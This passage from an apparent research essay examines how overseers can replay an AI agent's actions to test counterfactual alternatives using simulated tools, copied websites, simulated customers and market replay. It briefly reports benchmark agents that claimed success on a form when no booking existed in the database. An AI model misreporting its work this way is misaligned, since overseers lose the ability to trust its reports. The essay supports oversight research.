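Most of these stand-ins were built for training agents or testing software, and they can work well for both. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, entirely on simulated responses, and its success rate rose from 25.2% to 74.5% on AppWorld, whose applications it had not seen in training. Training in the simulator built by Lu and colleagues also improved a smaller model on tests with other tools. The Qwen Team (2026) report in *Qwen-AgentWorld* that training with a simulator can produce better agents than training in real environments alone. They also recommend simulators when an agent cannot practise on the real system because its actions are irreversible.

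However, gains from training don't show that the simulated responses were accurate. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with a simulator that had no access to earlier calls, and so no record of what the agent had changed. The same model still improved from 25.2% to 58.7%, so an agent can evidently learn a lot about using tools without consistent responses. Training also spreads the effect of errors over thousands of tasks, and developers can test the finished agent in an accurate environment, whereas an overseer has no such test for a counterfactual claim.

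A stub is enough to check whether an agent's calls are well formed, but only until the stub returns a response that differs from the real one. After that, the agent's requests may be reactions to something that would not have happened with the real service.

Some counterfactual questions can be answered without inventing any responses. Suppose the alternative action is to read the returns policy in the shop's own database, and the agent then issues the same £80 refund as before. The agent's only request to the payment service is already in the recording, so the saved response is probably what the service would have returned.

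For the half refund, the overseer can run the alternative branch once for each response that the service might plausibly give. A language model is convenient for this because the experimenter can tell it what to return. The Qwen Team use such instructions to make training harder, for example by returning incomplete results. If asking for a photo came out ahead whatever the service did, the overseer would not need to know which response was the real one. In the example above it does not. With an immediate payment the agent succeeds in 95% of runs, and with a held payment in none. If *p* is the probability that the service would have paid at once, asking for a photo is better only if

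0.95 × *p* > 0.90

which means that *p* has to be above about 95%. The stand-in cannot supply that probability, so the overseer would again need the shop's records of earlier half refunds.

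## Self-hosted copies of websites

Many agents work through a browser instead of calling a service directly. A stand-in for a website must supply every page, button and form the agent might reach, and keep them consistent from one click to the next. A replica is a working copy of a website that the experimenter hosts and can reset. An order placed on the copy disappears at the reset, along with the rest of the inside state, so premise 2 holds. Whether premise 3 holds depends on how closely the copy behaves like the real site on the pages each branch visits.

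Suppose the customer's lamp is damaged, and the agent orders a new one from the supplier's website. The overseer later asks whether it would have been better to order only the broken shade, which the supplier sells on a spare-parts page. On a copy of the site, the agent can place both orders as often as the experiment requires. The comparison is informative only if each order has the same result on the copy as it would have had on the real site.

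### Why experimenters leave the live web

In *WebHarbor*, the WebHarbor Team (2026) tried to run two well-known sets of tasks on the live sites they were written for. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager outdated. Some of those tasks were bound to expire, such as comparing business-class flights from Lisbon to Singapore on 15 March 2024. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures for an older set, Mind2Web, in which 12% of a sample expired within one year and nearly half of the original tasks expired within two.

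*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, hosts its own websites partly because live sites adapt to each account's history, their data becomes polluted, and resetting them does not always produce the same state. These problems matter more for replay than for ordinary testing because the two branches have to start from the same point.

A self-hosted copy can also lack features of the live site that a counterfactual may depend on. A developer measuring an agent's skill can treat a blocked page as noise, but for the overseer the block could be part of what would have happened. If the supplier's site would have blocked the agent on the spare-parts page, an attempt to order the shade would have failed, and a replay on a copy without bot detection would not show this.

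Changes to the original site also affect a self-hosted copy. An overseer asking about an order from March needs the site as it was in March, but a copy started in June will mostly capture the June version. Public web archives may have the old pages, but not the server behind them.

### How builders make and reset a copy

WebArena (2023) builds its sites with open-source software of the kind many real sites run on, and fills them with data imported from real sites. Its code-hosting site, for example, runs on GitLab's own software. This helps with counterfactuals because the software's ordinary functions work even if no test task uses them. But the approach works only when a site's software is public, and the software behind a lamp supplier's site usually isn't.

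*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides imitations of 11 commercial websites, including Amazon and Uber, built from scratch, with 112 tasks. The agent starts already logged in, and a program can check the result by reading the data that the agent's actions left in the browser's storage.

*WebHarbor* extends this approach to 153 sites and 3,518 tasks, and lets coding agents do most of the building.

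1. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser and records its pages, links, forms and images.
2. It writes a local version with its own server and database, and fills the database with products, user accounts and past orders.
3. It attempts every target task on the copy and adds whatever page, record or form turns out to be missing.
4. It adds near misses, such as products that meet all but one of the user's conditions, so that the right choice does not stand out.
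5. It freezes the database as a seed. To reset the site, the system puts the seed back, which takes 6.7 seconds on average. The builders check that the restored database matches the seed byte for byte.

Human reviewers then compare the copy with the real site, carry out each task and report faults back to the coding agents. The project took 57 people about five months.

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the human work on individual sites in *WebAnything*. One agent explores the real site and builds a copy, and a separate verifier tests a frozen version of the copy against evidence from the real site. When the verifier finds a fault, the builder repairs it from that evidence, or returns to the real site if the evidence doesn't show what the site should do. The team has built 244 copies this way. For the 84 with cost records, the recorded model calls averaged $2.63 per site, excluding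 some calls and all other computing costs. If the full cost is close to that, an overseer could afford to have a site copied to investigate a single case.

The overseer would still have to fill the copy with the right data. The accounts in *WebHarbor* are invented, but the shop's real account with its supplier may have a discount, a credit limit or a history of returns. The shop can copy only the account details that the supplier displays.

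The seed restores only the site's starting state. To branch from the middle of a run, the experimenter needs a snapshot that includes the working database, the browser's cookies and anything the server holds in memory. When Xie and colleagues restarted *WebHarbor*'s copy of Apple's website, the shopping bag was kept but the login was lost. If the site is deterministic, the experimenter can also reach the branching point by repeating the recorded actions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark with ten such sites, gives each task a fixed seed, so the same actions always produce the same pages.

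Running several branches at once is easier. The sites in *OSWorld 2.0* identify each agent by a browser cookie and keep its data separate, so two branches can use the same copy without seeing each other's orders.

### Pages built for the expected route

Copying all of Amazon is infeasible, so the WebHarbor team uses the tasks to choose what to build. Each task specifies the pages the agent will need, the facts it must find there, the actions it must take and the changes it should leave in the database. The coding agent adds other pages and products to make the site look natural and the task reasonably hard, but a typical copy has only about 50 to 200 main items.

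This suits a benchmark, where the builder knows the tasks in advance. In a replay, the alternative branch often departs from the known route of the original. Someone copying a lamp supplier's site would probably support ordering a replacement lamp, but might not think of ordering a spare shade. An agent that tried to order the shade might then find no spare-parts page, or one whose order button does nothing. It would probably give up or buy the whole lamp, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that ordering the shade was a bad idea.

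Such gaps are common in copies that coding agents build alone. WebHarbor's pilot study of 26 sites found broken or shallow interactions in 14, such as buttons that did not respond, and visual defects in 13. Coding agents could complete the target tasks and still leave the surrounding pages shallow. Human review reduces these faults, but the reviewers also work through the target tasks, so they are most likely to find faults on the expected routes.

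The Microsoft Mage Team ran into the same limit in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026). To run all 643 WebVoyager tasks on *WebHarbor*'s copies of the same 15 sites, the team first had to add missing pages, controls and database records, even though *WebHarbor*'s builders had started from those tasks.

A copy's appearance is a poor guide to how much of it works. Xie and colleagues compared their own *WebAnything* copies of five sites with *WebHarbor*'s. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, three annotators judged the *WebAnything* version closer to the original in 12 cases and equally close in two. But the *WebAnything* copies passed 19 of 30 interaction tests, while *WebHarbor*'s passed 23. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the better-looking copies did not work better. *WebAnything*'s copy of the Cambridge Dictionary, for instance, showed no message when a user looked up a word that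 doesn't exist. An agent that takes an unexpected route is more likely than others to need such a message.

The experimenter also cannot rely on the builder's own checks. Xie and colleagues examined 219 cases in which the builder had passed its copy. The independent verifier failed 139 of them and had concrete evidence of a fault in 39. The two checks often covered different versions or conditions, so these figures do not give an error rate for the builder, but they are a good reason to have someone else test the copy.

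If the overseer knows both actions in advance, the builder can include both as target tasks. The agent's later steps are harder to list, so the experimenter may need to run the alternative branch, add any missing pages and run it again. Missing pages are easy to spot in the log, but the log looks normal when a page accepts an order that the real supplier would have refused.

Each added page also needs evidence of what the real site does, or it becomes another invented response. It makes sense to follow Xie and colleagues' rule here and have the builder look at the real site again instead of treating a guess as an observation. But the builder can look only as far as the last step before payment, which is also where ClawBench stops its agents. How the supplier handles an order for a single shade remains a guess unless somebody buys one.

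### Four agents on live and copied sites

AGI Inc, the company behind *REAL*, argues that an agent that can do tasks on the company's replica sites should be able to do them on the real ones. In a small published test of a related idea, the WebHarbor team compared four agents' success rates on WebVoyager's live sites with their rates on copies of those sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Change in points |
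|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

Every agent did better on the copies, which the team attributes to fewer outdated pages and access restrictions. The agents ranked in the same order as on the live sites. A random ranking would match that order one time in 24, so the result is some evidence that similar skills lead to success on the copies and the live sites.

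The distances between the agents changed a great deal, however. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by only 1.7 on the copies. GPT-5.1's lead over Qwen3-VL-4B grew from 3.3 points to 11.9. Taking the live score as the true value, the copies overstated GPT-5.1's success by 8.8 points more than Qwen3-VL-235B's:

10.5 + (10.0 − 18.8) = 1.7

The ranking stayed the same on the copies because the gap on the live sites happened to be larger than 8.8 points. A hypothetical fifth agent that scored 60% on the live sites and gained the same 4.4 points on the copies as Orchard-4B would have beaten GPT-5.1 on the live sites but lost to it by about 10 points on the copies.

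Four agents are also too few to show that rankings carry over in general. The reported correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.80, but with four points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to nearly 1. The comparison matched the sites but not necessarily the tasks, so some of the change may not be due to copying.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* reports the opposite pattern. On the expanded copies of the same 15 sites, five other agents scored between 12.8 and 33.1 points below their published live results, and their ranking changed, with OpenWebRL-4B rising from fourth to second. The grading also differed. The usual judge for the live tasks looks at the final screenshot and is lenient about what the agent says it did, while the Mage team's program checks which pages the agent visited and what changed in the database. Some of the fall therefore reflects stricter marking. Isolating the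 effect of copying would require running the same agents on the same tasks with the same judge, on the live sites and the copies at about the same time.

Even if a copy preserved the ranking of agents perfectly, that would be little evidence that it compares two actions by one agent correctly. An agent's score is an average over hundreds of tasks, so one bad page hardly affects it, and often affects the other agents' scores too. The overseer's two actions send the same agent to different pages of one site, and the whole error can come from a single page. Suppose ordering the lamp succeeds in 80% of runs on both the real site and the copy. Ordering the shade succeeds in 90% of runs on the real site, but a third of the runs need a page missing from the copy, which reduces the rate there to 60%. Ordering the lamp would then look better on the copy, although ordering the shade succeeds more often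 on the real site.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of models requires matched conditions but not identical paths. That is reasonable for models, but when an overseer compares two actions, they want to measure the difference between the resulting paths, so the copied website has to be accurate along both. The paper also regards controlled and live tests as complementary, with neither able to replace the other.

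### What copies do well

Copies have proved useful for training. Other researchers had trained a small model further on live websites. The WebHarbor team started from the same version of the model and used the same method, but trained it on copies. On two live-web benchmarks, the agent trained on copies averaged 75.8%, and the agent trained on live sites averaged 70.6%. The training on copies excluded all 15 sites in WebVoyager, one of the two benchmarks, so the agent had never seen copies of the sites it was tested on there.

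The comparison is imperfect because the live-trained agent's scores came from its developers' earlier report, and the sites may have changed since then. The team also trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters. Still, the agent trained on copies could hardly have done so well if they had mainly taught it habits that fail on real sites. But an agent can learn general skills from an environment that gets many particular responses wrong, as with the simulated tools in the previous section.

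The experimenter can also read all of the copy's state, which helps replay more directly. A program can compare the databases at the end of the two branches and list every order, message and setting that differs. *WebHarbor*'s graders compare the database before and after a run, and fail any run that changed something it shouldn't have. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, the same kind of check caught agents that filled in a form and reported success when the database contained no booking.

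An experimenter can also change only one feature of a copy. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. The tasks and data stay fixed, so any change in success comes from the version. Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to such changes, and agents that read the page's text became vulnerable too after training on a single version. An overseer who is unsure what the supplier's site looked like in March could run both actions on several layouts. If ordering the shade gives the better result on all of them, the exact layout probably doesn't matter.

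### What copies leave out

*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a study of how to test agents on live sites, points out that simulated sites lack some of the difficulties of the real web. Yuan and colleagues report that their own generated sites, which have no server, cannot reproduce prices or availability that change by the second, or several people changing the same data at once. *WebHarbor* has servers and databases, but it replaces live tickers and some interactive maps with static content, and it fixes the date for tasks that depend on it.

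These omissions do not affect all actions equally. The table shows how some of them could distort the lamp example.

| Usually missing from a copy | What the real site might do | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | Sell the last shade to someone else | Favors actions that take longer |
| Changing stock and prices | Raise the price before the agent orders | Distorts any action that involves waiting |
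| Fraud checks | Hold an unusual order for review | Favors unusual orders |
| Delays and errors | Fail to load a page | Favors actions that need many pages |
| Outgoing email | Send a link to confirm the order | Penalises actions that depend on the email |

An experimenter can add some of these back. Yuan and colleagues put pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays into their sites because they think clean environments make agents look more robust than they are. *WAREX* measured the effect of network and server faults by using a proxy that replaces some pages with errors. The table gives the success rates of agents that used GPT-4o.

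| Benchmark | Type of site | No added faults | Network fault | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Self-hosted | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | Replica | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | Live | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

When a network fault stops a page from loading, a person would usually reload it. On WebArena, an agent that met such a fault stopped after about three steps on average, compared with nearly 13 without one, and often reported that the task was impossible. Telling the agent to refresh the page after these errors raised its success rate from 3.7% to 7.1% on WebArena and from 2% to 41% on WebVoyager. These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models are much better at these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page, which covers a larger set of tasks, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%. Current agents probably recover from a failed page more often,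 so the size of these drops is out of date.

Adding faults does not necessarily make a copy respond like the real site. When *WAREX* delayed the scripts that make pages interactive, agents' success hardly changed on the live sites but was affected more on the copies. Copies load fewer scripts, so each delayed one matters more. The agents and their browser tools also differed between the benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

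Faults are unlikely to lower both success rates equally, because the branch that loads more pages has more chances to fail. Suppose each page on the supplier's site fails 2% of the time, and the agent gives up whenever one does. If ordering the lamp takes five pages and finding the right shade takes 20, the chances of getting through without a fault are

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If both actions succeed in 90% of runs on a copy without faults, they would succeed in about 81% and 60% of runs on the real site, a 21-point difference that would not show up on the copy. Success rates would drop much less for an agent that reloads failed pages, so the experimenter needs to know how the agent recovers as well as how often pages fail.

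Other buyers are harder to add to the copy. The overseer could script another customer to take the last shade on the second day and see how the agent responds, but the copy doesn't show how likely that was.

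## People whose responses cannot be repeated

An experimenter can copy a supplier's website, but not the customer whose lamp arrived damaged. Premise 4 holds only if she responds to the photo request as she would have while she was still waiting for her £80.

### Why the customer cannot be put back

Suppose the shop takes the refund back and the agent then asks the customer for a photo to prove her claim. She remembers receiving £80 and losing it again, so she may think the shop is accusing her of fraud. Her reply is good evidence of how people react when a shop withdraws a refund, but the overseer asked about a customer who had not yet received one.

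Her circumstances have changed too. She may have bought another lamp with the money and thrown away the damaged one, so that she can no longer photograph it. If she has posted a review, other customers may have acted on it, and this problem is greater in markets. Waiting for her next damaged order doesn't help either, because by then she knows that this shop pays without proof.

The shop could let her keep the refund and ask what she would have done, but her answer would only tell the shop what she thinks she would have done. Saying she would have sent a photo is easier than taking and uploading one, and she has nothing at stake when she answers. She may not know how long she would have waited before giving up. One of the main reasons to ask for photos is to separate honest claims from false ones, and her answer could not help with that because a customer who had invented the damage would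 also say yes.

The shop could instead send the request to other customers who are still waiting for their money. With enough customers, this becomes a randomised trial, but it gives only an average effect. To continue the alternative branch for the original customer, the experimenter needs a stand-in for her.

### Rebuilding a customer from the record

The simplest stand-in, which repeats a customer's recorded messages, fails because a recorded "yes" or "that one" stops making sense as soon as the agent asks a different question (Luo and Gao, 2026, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*). At Meta, Luo and Gao instead use a language model that receives the customer's original requests, answers and tone, and rephrases them to fit the new conversation. The model must raise every original request, add none, and answer a question only if the record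 contains the answer.

The last rule prevents the model from inventing facts, but also from answering the overseer's question, because the record contains no photo and no sign of whether the customer would have taken one. If the experimenter relaxes the rule, the model makes up the customer's response.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, faced the same difficulty when they replayed 351 sessions in which real people had worked with agents on websites, games and other products. For each session, a model wrote a profile of the person, and a simulated user with that profile worked with a different agent. One real user had chosen alternate history as the topic of a YouTube channel, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The judge called this a major departure from the user's goal. But the new agent may have suggested different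 topics, and nobody knows which the real user would have picked.

Other errors were clearer. One simulated user called the result "perfect" both when an agent delivered a logo and a banner and when another agent delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere. Another accepted a lower-resolution image even though the real user had repeatedly asked for "8k".

A profile can also carry the first agent's effects into the alternative branch. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who is labeled as frustrated in the records because the original agent was unhelpful. A simulator given this label will write angry messages even to an excellent agent.

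One example of the problem is a shopping agent that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 20% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 80% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If a simulator is told in advance whether each conversation will end in a purchase, and purchases are as common as in the records, its simulated customers will buy 50% of the time, whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends the second item would succeed with 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones.

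In the refund example, the customer's friendliest messages probably came after she received her money. A profile that described her as easily satisfied would make the simulated customer accept the photo request too readily. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, or updating the customer's mood each turn based on what has happened so far. The overseer should therefore ignore everything the customer wrote after the refund, which leaves little more than her complaint about a damaged item.

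### What the hidden instructions fix in advance

Most tests of customer-service agents use a simulated user, a language model playing an invented customer, rather than trying to reproduce a particular real person. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

1. The simulated user receives an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is and what she wants.
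2. It writes to the agent, which replies or calls tools. The simulated user sees the replies but not the tool calls.
3. The conversation continues until the simulated user sends a marker that ends it.
4. A program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state, and whether the agent gave the customer the information she needed.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whatever saves her the most money. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. Under the shop's rules, the only correct result is that she returns the bottle.

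Each instruction must lead to a single outcome because the program accepts only one final database. If an instruction omitted the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they found no such ambiguities, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems.

This makes grading reliable, but it fixes in advance the answer to a counterfactual question about a customer. Mei Davis wants the same things however the agent treats her. To test the photo request this way, someone would have to write into the instruction whether the customer sends a photo, so the result would be that person's guess. If the instruction didn't include this, the result would be the language model's guess.

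Later benchmarks keep the basic design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives the simulated user its own tools, so its actions and reports depend on the state of a shared environment. This limits the facts it can invent, but doesn't show how long a real customer would keep following the agent's directions. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service but still gives each simulated customer predefined goals.

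Simulated users also depart from their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from the agents, and reports that they broke their instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs. The agent's score hardly reflected the most common kind of breach.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

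The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. Its success rate was lower with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than people. The table compares the messages that people and GPT-4o wrote as customers.

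| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposed a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one airline task, the agent had the wrong reservation. The human customer replied "No" and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway. In a shop task, GPT-4o gave full details in complete sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

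Simulated users also rated the service more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its ratings of overall performance were higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

Newer models may not imitate people more closely. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

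The human participants were also playing assigned roles. They had no actual lamp to return or money to lose, so the study probably understates how often real customers give up.

### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experimenter who used a different customer model in each branch could mistake that 9-point difference for an effect of the agent's action.

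They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. The agent's success rate with American participants was close to that overall, at 45.2%, but within each level the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

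Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance in the five runs that defined the levels. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, and would then count as one that never succeeds. Chance explains less of the gap at the 60% level, where it could have either raised or lowered the simulated rate.

The errors also varied by dialect, with an average gap of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 points, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The same simulated customer can therefore represent some people less accurately than others.

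The causes of failure also differed. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, the researchers attributed 62.2% of failures to the user and 24.5% to the agent. With simulated users, they attributed 40.0% to the user and 48.9% to the agent. An overseer who relied on the simulation would spend more time correcting the agent's mistakes and less on helping it handle misunderstandings.

### Simulated customers and real purchases

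Role-players cannot show whether someone would really have spent money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for partners for their adult children. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each at up to three points. A simulator received the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Both messages followed the same history, so the simulator could not get an easier conversation than the real customer had.

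| Stage of the next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

On average, the simulator placed customers too close to a purchase, by 0.09 of a stage for those who went on to buy and 0.40 for those who did not. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Among non-buyers, the share of messages that showed a decision to buy was 4.3% for both real and simulated customers, so the simulator did not invent purchases. A simulator based on another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced nearly the same pattern.

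Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The average error across all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but non-buyers were still 0.10 too close to a purchase, and buyers were now 0.19 too far from one. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this contrast. Suppose that half of the customers with a certain history write "Busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A simulator given only the history should write "Busy" half the time. It will look too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, even though it matches the customers as a whole exactly. This objection doesn't explain the overall shift towards buying before the instruction, which is better evidence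 that simulators are too cooperative.

For the same reason, any simulator is limited in what it can show about one past case. The refund customer had private reasons to be patient or impatient, and her messages may not mention them. At best, a simulator shows how people who had written the same messages would usually respond. Including her eventual behavior in the simulator's input would reintroduce the error that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe.

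Chen's study covers one service, relies on a model to label the messages, and tests only the next message rather than whole conversations. Small errors might grow over several turns, or a real refusal might be delayed rather than lost.

### Alternatives that depend on refusal or patience

The earlier example of error between branches assumed a simulated customer who gives up too easily after a photo request. These studies suggest that simulated customers are more often too patient. This error matters most when the two actions require different amounts of patience from the customer. Paying at once requires nothing from her, but the photo request works only if she replies.

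Suppose an agent that pays at once refunds the right amount in 75% of cases, since some claims deserve only a partial refund. If it asks for a photo first and the customer sends one, it gets the amount right 90% of the time. If she doesn't send one, she receives nothing, which counts as a failure.

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who send a photo | 70% | 95% |
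| Success after asking for a photo | 63% | 85.5% |
| Success after paying at once | 75% | 75% |
| Asking minus paying, in points | −12 | +10.5 |

In the replay, asking for photos would look like the better choice, although it gives worse results with real customers. The error is zero for the original action and 22.5 points for the alternative. If an alternative asked several questions, real customers would have more chances to leave, and the simulator could be wrong about their response to each question.

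In Chen's data, the simulator's error was much larger for one sales approach than for another. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulator therefore overstated interest by 29.9 points after the pitch but only 1.2 points after the question, so a comparison based on simulated customers would overstate the advantage of pitching by nearly 29 points.

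An overly cooperative simulated customer can also make an action look worse than it is. In an earlier example, asking for photos saved the shop £5 per claim by deterring false claims. If the hidden instruction describes a damaged lamp and a customer who wants her money, the simulation has no false claims to deter. The replay would then include the cost of handling photos but not the saving.

Excessive cooperation matters less when the customer receives the same message in both branches. For example, the branches might differ only in whether the agent reads the returns policy before issuing the refund.

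### What simulators are good for

The main argument for simulated users is that they can be reset. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same simulated customers repeatedly and found that it solved over 60% of the shop tasks on average, but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. Researchers could not measure this consistency by putting one real person through the same complaint eight times. Simulating the customer cost about $0.23 per task in 2024, so researchers can also test many agents under the same conditions.

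Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using user simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. They say researchers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold. Agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model, but they think any claim about real users must still be tested with people. Luo and Gao use adaptive replay to retest an agent after a repair, and they also do not treat simulated customers as equivalent to real ones.

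There is some evidence that simulated users can support broad comparisons between agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed, using about 1,000 sessions per agent, and then by the reactions of each of six simulators. The best simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real one. Without ties, that means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism had a correlation of 0.44, or 26 pairs. As with copied websites, this is little evidence that a simulator can compare two actions by one agent.

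Researchers can directly test whether a simulator responds to a change in the agent as people do. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 shopping conversations in which they randomly assigned people to a good recommender or a deliberately unhelpful one. The average frustration rating was 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one. A realistic simulator should show a similar increase in frustration, even if its builders used only conversations with the good recommender. Simulators that drew on human conversations adapted more realistically than one given only written instructions, but all differed noticeably from people.

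Existing methods for evaluating simulated users can miss that the users approve broken work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to do this, then scored them with three such methods. These users' combined scores were higher than those of simulated users without that instruction.

In the refund case, the overseer can still learn something by testing the agent with scripted customers, such as one who sends a photo at once, one who complains and one who stops replying. If the agent sends six reminders to the customer who stopped replying, or refuses a refund to one who has explained that she has no camera, it has a fault that needs fixing, however rare such customers are.

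## Markets, traffic and other agents that adapt

In a market or on a road, many parties respond to the agent and to one another, so changing one action can alter what all of them do next. Premise 4 then requires each party to respond as it would have if the agent had really acted differently. An experimenter can treat these parties in three ways, each of which holds something different constant.

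| Treatment of the others | What stays constant | What the agent's action can change |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed from a log | Every recorded action and its timing | Nothing the others do |
| Governed by a fixed rule | The rule that links a situation to an action | Their actions |
| Free to adapt | Their starting point and how they learn | Their actions and their rules |

A model trained on recorded traffic follows a fixed rule once its training has ended, even though nobody wrote the rule by hand. A party that is free to adapt can change the rule it follows. For example, a trader who keeps losing money to one strategy may stop offering the trades that strategy depends on.

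### A purchase that looks profitable in the log

An order book lists the prices at which traders on an exchange are offering to buy and sell. Suppose an agent bought 100 shares at £10.00 and sold them an hour later at £10.05. The overseer asks whether it should have bought 300. When the agent began buying, the book contained these offers to sell:

| Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|
| £10.00 | 100 |
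| £10.01 | 100 |
| £10.02 | 100 |

In the alternative branch, the agent buys 100 shares three times, a minute apart, and later sells all 300 at £10.05 a share. If the sellers only repeat their recorded actions, the agent pays £10.00, £10.01 and £10.02 a share. Real sellers might notice the first purchase, expect more buying and raise their prices to £10.06 and then £10.12.

| | Buy 100 | Buy 300 |
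|---|---|---|
| Cost in the log replay | £1,000 | £3,003 |
| Cost if sellers react | £1,000 | £3,018 |
| Money from the later sale | £1,005 | £3,015 |
| Profit in the log replay | £5 | £12 |
| Profit if sellers react | £5 | −£3 |

The replay makes the larger purchase look £7 better when it is actually £8 worse. This £15 error comes entirely from the estimate for the larger purchase, because the log already contains what the sellers did after the original one.

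In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) compared replayed and reacting traders in the same simulator. For the replay, they fed an hour of recorded orders into a simulated exchange and added one buy order twice the size of the best available offer. The exchange matched this order against the recorded ones, so the purchase raised the price at first. The price then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded orders kept arriving at their original prices.

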